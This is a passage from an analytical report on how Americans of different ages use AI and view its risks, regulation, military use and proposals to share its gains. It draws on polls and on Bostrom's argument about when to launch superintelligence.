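Using other sources for the share of non-users changes the estimated share of refusers, but it is still no higher in Gen Z than among boomers. PYMNTS (2026), a news and research company that covers payments, counts 29.6% of Gen Z and 66.7% of boomers and older people as non-users, which gives 17% and 21% refusers. Numerator's own figures suggest fewer refusers in both generations. It found that 77% of Gen Z used AI, so 13% would be refusers. HomePage News' *Numerator* (2026) reports that 80% of millennials and 76% of Gen X used AI, but its figure for boomers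 covers only tools built into other services. The boomer rate can be estimated from Retail Customer Experience's *More consumers using AI tools but still lots of mistrust* (2026), which reports that 71% of all Numerator's respondents used AI. If the four generations were equally large, about 51% of boomers would be users and 16% would be refusers.

The headline contrast between young and older non-users arises mostly because more of the older ones just haven't started using AI yet. If 20 in every 100 people of each generation refuse to use AI, and 35 in every 100 young people are non-users, refusers make up 57% of young non-users. If 63 in every 100 boomers are non-users, refusers make up only 32% of them. As more older people take up AI, the share of refusers among the remaining older non-users should rise to match that among young non-users.

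In Pew's survey, 51% of adults were non-users, and 40% of those non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. By that measure, about 20% of adults are firm refusers.

Younger and older people may have different reasons for not using AI. In Numerator's survey, 35% of boomer non-users said they did not understand AI tools well enough. PYMNTS's *57% of US Adults Use Gen AI as Millennials Pull Ahead* reports that more than four in ten boomer non-users gave lack of exposure to the tools as their main reason, whereas younger non-users were more put off by what AI might do to the job market. Only 14% of Pew's non-users gave fear of disapproval as even a minor reason for avoiding chatbots, although most of those non-users were over 50.

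Numerator also reports that age explains just 2% of the variation in "AI acceptance", a score that combines people's opinion of AI, the benefits they see in it and how much they use it. This figure could understate the differences between age groups. If young people use AI more but like it less, the two differences partly cancel out in the combined score. A calculation that measures only a steady rise or fall with age would also miss a pattern in which the youngest and oldest are both more negative than the people in between, which Retail Customer Experience reports in Numerator's data.

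### Use by choice and use by necessity

Lichtenberg argues that young people took up video games and social media for fun, often against their parents' wishes, but took up AI because schools and employers told them to.

Demands from school or work probably explain only part of young adults' chatbot use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, including 54% who used them to search for information, 33% for fun and 20% for emotional support or advice. Some of the searching is probably for coursework. But about half of young users used chatbots for fun and nearly a third for emotional support or advice, which teachers and employers are unlikely to have required.

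Work seems to make people use AI more often. In Numerator's survey, 48% of frequent users used AI for professional purposes, compared with 25% of infrequent users. That could be because employers require it or because the tools suit certain jobs. Some young workers want more from their employers. In a Deloitte survey (2026), a third of Gen Z respondents said the AI tools available to them at work were only somewhat sufficient or not sufficient at all.

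Studying may also affect how often people use AI. In the Annenberg survey, the share of under-30s who used AI almost every day fell from 25% in February–March 2026 to 14% in June–July, while the share in each older group fell by five or six points. The larger fall among under-30s could be explained by many of them using AI mainly for coursework and stopping when term ended. However, with little more than 200 respondents under 30, the difference between the falls could easily be due to chance.

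Among workers in Annenberg's spring survey, heavy AI users were not more worried about their jobs than others. About 42% of heavy users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 39% of light users and 46% of non-users. If people used AI because they feared falling behind, heavy users should have been more worried.

Most chatbot users seem to benefit from them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, which is about 61% and 10% of users. Young users may be less satisfied than older ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Gen Z gave AI platforms the lowest score of any generation on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, 69 out of 100 against 73 overall. Gen Z was also the generation most likely to say that AI would create financial opportunities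 for them, so people can be less satisfied with AI products and still hope to gain from them.

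## Views on AI risk, regulation and sharing the gains

Since 2023, young Americans have become more worried that AI is making school and work worse, but less worried that it will kill everyone. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a poor explanation for their growing scepticism.

### Fear of human extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. When YouGov asked 1,099 adults three years later, the shares were 43% and 44%. The margin of error on that comparison is about 11 points, so the two groups may still differ modestly, but by far less than 30 points. The share of all adults who were concerned was almost the same in both polls (46% and 45%), although it was as low as 37% in March 2025, according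 to YouGov (2025).

Much of the gap in 2023 was not specific to AI. In the same poll, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over. The younger group was also much more worried about climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. Three in ten adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade.

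YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found a smaller gap in a February and March survey that asked about "a technology" ending humanity, without naming AI. Among adults under 30, 45% were concerned, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over, a difference slightly larger than the margin of error. Some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear or biological weapons.

In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, under-30s' concern about extinction fell by 17 points in YouGov's polls. The two pollsters recruit people differently, but that should affect trends less than levels.

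### Catastrophe, jobs and everyday harms

YouGov's spring 2026 poll also covered more ordinary harms. The table gives the percentage who were very or somewhat concerned about each.

| Possible result of AI | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the human race | 43 | 43 | 48 | 44 |
| Harmful weapons | 66 | 69 | 76 | 75 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 70 | 70 | 80 | 82 |
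| Power concentrated in technology companies | 68 | 72 | 78 | 75 |
| Worse mental health | 64 | 69 | 82 | 68 |
| Less face-to-face contact | 70 | 73 | 80 | 89 |

The youngest group is less worried than the oldest about every harm in the table except extinction, where they are level. Most of the gaps could be due to chance, because YouGov asked each person about only ten of the fifteen harms. The sample also comes from an opt-in panel, where young people tend to look more positive about AI, so a random sample might find them somewhat more worried about extinction than the oldest group.

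Answers about jobs depend heavily on the wording of the question. In this poll, 41% of adults under 30 were *very* concerned about human jobs being replaced, compared with 61% of people aged 65 and over. But when YouGov asked a month earlier about technology's effect on "the job market", young people were more alarmed than older people (40% against 28%). That fits the suggestion that young people worry most when a question makes them think of finding work.

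Workers' concern about losing their job, or some of their hours or pay, to AI has barely changed, while other worries have risen and fallen. YouGov found that 35% were concerned in both July 2023 and June 2025, and 36% in spring 2026. Concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025. If the two fears had a common cause, such as frightening news about AI, they would probably have moved together.

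Regular users of AI tools are generally more hopeful than other people about what AI will do for society. But in 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Some of this difference may have been due to age, since young people were both more worried and more likely to use AI.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in May and June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. So about a third of the voters who named AI expected extinction, compared with 27% of everyone else. Rounding could move that third by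 up to 20 points either way, but many of the people who care most about AI are evidently concerned about something other than extinction.

None of these polls reports a correlation between individuals' answers about extinction and their answers about jobs or daily life. In YouGov's spring poll, 76% of adults were concerned about job replacement and 45% about extinction, so the share concerned about both could have been anywhere from 21% to 45%.

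AI ranked low as an issue in The Argument's poll and in Harvard IOP's spring survey of young people, which suggests that it did not strongly influence most votes in the November 2026 midterm elections. But both polls took place months before the election, and neither shows whether AI affected how young people voted or whether they turned out.

### Regulation and the pace of development

Age makes little difference to whether Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew's February 2026 survey, between 61% and 65% of each age group said it was, and Gottfried and colleagues report that only 2% of all adults said it was advancing too slowly. A May YouGov poll for *The Economist* found a larger difference. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, while a third of younger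 adults thought the pace was about right.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same panel about regulation and local data centres in February–March and June–July 2026. The table gives percentages by age.

| View | Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar | 70 | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| | Jun–Jul | 74 | 64 | 67 | 70 |
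| Oppose new data centres in their area | Feb–Mar | 58 | 52 | 45 | 41 |
| | Jun–Jul | 70 | 60 | 58 | 57 |

The difference between the youngest and oldest groups on regulation is small enough to be due to chance. The gap between parties is much larger. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that government had done too little. Young people view AI more negatively, but they don't stand out on regulation, partly because older people who are less gloomy about AI also want more of it regulated.

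Views on data centres differ more clearly by age, although opposition rose in every group between the two surveys. Environmental concern is probably one reason for the difference, and money may be another. In the spring, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, compared with 25% of people aged 65 and over. More of the older group were unsure, but the gap remains wide when unsure respondents are excluded (about 70% against 38%). If AI raised electricity bills, young people would bear that cost whether or not it took their jobs.

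Many Americans want AI regulated but doubt that the government will do it well. In Pew's survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 81% wanted the government to have the power to block the release of an AI system it found to pose a risk. Only 9% thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

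### Military use

In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, Gen Z opposed letting AI choose military targets by 69% to 24%. Their opposition does not seem to come from trust in human commanders. When YouGov asked whom people trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 40% of adults under 30 chose American military leaders, compared with 65% of people aged 65 and over. Only 5% of the younger group chose the military's AI systems, while 21% said they trusted both equally, which could mean they trusted neither, and 34% were unsure.

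### Preferences in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. People in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, and agreement rose with age, education and income.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for governing AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to promote innovation or to ensure safety, gave authority to government or to technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for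 international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

The findings give the stake argument mixed support. Occupation did not predict support for regulation, although people in jobs that AI threatens should have more reason to want it. But respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs put less emphasis on safety than others did. This may be because they stand to gain from AI and are therefore keener on innovation, but greater confidence in their ability to adapt could also explain it.

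People who thought AI was risky, or expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly. The survey cannot show whether those beliefs caused the preference, because it randomised only the features of the proposals.

### Years of life as a stake

Years of life may be the largest thing a person could gain or lose from AI, and an economic stake doesn't include them. A 25-year-old would lose far more years than a 75-year-old if advanced AI killed everyone, but the 75-year-old would have more reason to want it soon if it cured the diseases of old age.

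The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. His models allow for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, and for extra years of life being worth less to people who already have many. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his models, giving extra weight to people who are worse off makes the best launch date even earlier.

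A simplified example with invented numbers shows why age matters. Suppose success would give everyone alive another 500 years, launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting 20 years would cut that risk to 10%. A 25-year-old has a 97% chance of surviving the wait, compared with 15% for a 75-year-old.

| Expected further years of life | 25-year-old | 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 400 | 400 |
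| Wait 20 years | about 456 | about 78 |

The 25-year-old should prefer to wait and the 75-year-old should want to launch now. The difference comes almost entirely from the older person's small chance of living to see a later launch.

The size of the medical gain matters just as much. Suppose instead that the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never, and that without it a 25-year-old can expect 55 more years and a 75-year-old 12. If it added only ten years to each life, the 25-year-old would gain on average only if the risk of death from launching were below 15% (10/65), and the 75-year-old only if it were below 45% (10/22). If it added 500 years, those limits would rise to 90% and 98%. Bostrom's argument is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly make lives very long.

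It also leaves out future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that he originally planned a second analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk, and that other factors matter for deciding what is best overall. One critic replied that the person-affecting view obviously should not be the basis for society's decisions. Bostrom answered that societies usually decide on an even narrower basis, since voters care little about people who might live thousands of years from now and relatively little about foreigners alive today. His answer describes how societies behave but does not show that they are right to ignore people not yet born.

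In Annenberg's spring survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 43% of adults under 30. This was the largest age gap in optimism across the 13 subjects Annenberg covered. AI use would predict the opposite, because heavy users were far more hopeful about medical research than non-users (72% against 31%), and heavy use was more common among the young. Quinnipiac, however, found little difference between Gen Z and baby boomers on whether AI would do more good than harm in health care.

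Older people are at least as likely as the young to say AI is developing too fast and to want more regulation. If people reasoned as in the example, older people would instead be the most impatient for AI to advance. The young would also be more afraid of extinction, as they were in 2023, but that gap has mostly disappeared. Most people probably do not expect AI to extend their lives by decades, let alone centuries, in which case they have no reason to weigh that gain against the risk. Older people may also care about what happens to their grandchildren.

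### Proposals to share the gains

Several politicians and executives have proposed giving everyone a financial stake in AI. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an "American Equity Fund". According to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026), companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. Every adult would receive regular payments in cash and shares. At 2.5% a year, the original owners' stake in a company would halve in about 27 years.

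A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund overseen by an independent commission, Newsday (2026) reports. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support a share as high as 50%, according to Fortune (2026).

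If $7 trillion were divided equally among roughly 270 million American adults, each share would be about $26,000. A fund that paid out 4% annually would give each adult about $1,000 a year. For the hypothetical 24-year-old who owned $5,000 in shares and stood to lose $75,000 if AI cut her wages by 5%, 40 years of these payments would offset a little over half of the loss. Her financial stake in AI would be several times larger, but her labour stake would still matter more.

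The same tax could leave an older shareholder worse off. If the 64-year-old with $400,000 in shares had a fifth of that money in the affected companies, he would lose $40,000 and gain a $26,000 interest in the fund. He would also have fewer years to collect the payments. A public fund would therefore tend to move wealth from old to young as well as from rich to poor.

Accounts for individual children are a smaller version of the idea. A 2025 US tax law provides $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track American shares. At 6% growth a year, the deposit would be worth about $2,900 when the child turned 18. The first of these children will reach that age in 2043, so the deposits do nothing for today's young adults.

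### Who supports public ownership

Verasight found that 69% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was highest among people aged 18 to 29, at 81%, but varied little by education or income. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the similar support across incomes, since poorer people would gain more relative to what they have and richer people are more likely to own the affected shares.

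Verasight randomly assigned respondents to a version of the question that did or did not mention Sanders. Overall support was 64% when the question named him. The five-point difference could be due to chance, but support among Republicans fell from 59% to 48%. The wording may have raised support in both versions, because it offered the public a valuable asset without mentioning possible drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) lists objections that respondents might have considered, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment.

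The age pattern reverses when the proposal is a right to buy shares. InvestmentNews' *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 adults in which 67% said anyone who wants to invest in AI's growth should be able to. Support was nearly 78% among people aged 65 and over and 55% in Gen Z. DealMaker, which commissioned the survey, provides technology for selling investments to ordinary people and would benefit from wider access.

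The two results fit the stake argument well. Someone with no savings gains little from permission to buy shares in OpenAI, but would benefit as much as anyone else from a free share in a public fund. But the surveys also differed in other ways, and DealMaker's question used the language of investing, which may have appealed less to young people for reasons besides a lack of savings. Asking the same sample about both proposals would be a fairer test.

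### Whether a public stake would make AI more popular

Altman and Sanders present public ownership as a way to spread wealth, and in Sanders's case power, rather than as a way to make people like AI. DealMaker's survey comes closer to linking the two, with 58% of respondents saying that AI's contribution to inequality was already affecting their opinion of the leading AI companies. This suggests sharing the gains might improve the companies' reputation, but people often misjudge what would change their minds, and a better opinion of OpenAI would not necessarily extend to AI in general.

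None of these surveys tested whether expecting a share of the gains makes people more favourable to AI. Owning shares changed political attitudes in the experiments in Israel and England, but perhaps only because participants had to keep making decisions about the shares. A national fund would make those decisions for people, so an automatic payment might change attitudes less than a much smaller account that people managed themselves.

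A stake could also influence the government. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that public ownership would tie the public interest to AI companies' profits and encourage the government to remove regulations that reduce those profits. Voters who received a yearly payment might also press politicians to remove them. That would be a problem for many of the scheme's supporters, since large majorities in the same Verasight survey wanted both public ownership and stricter control of AI.
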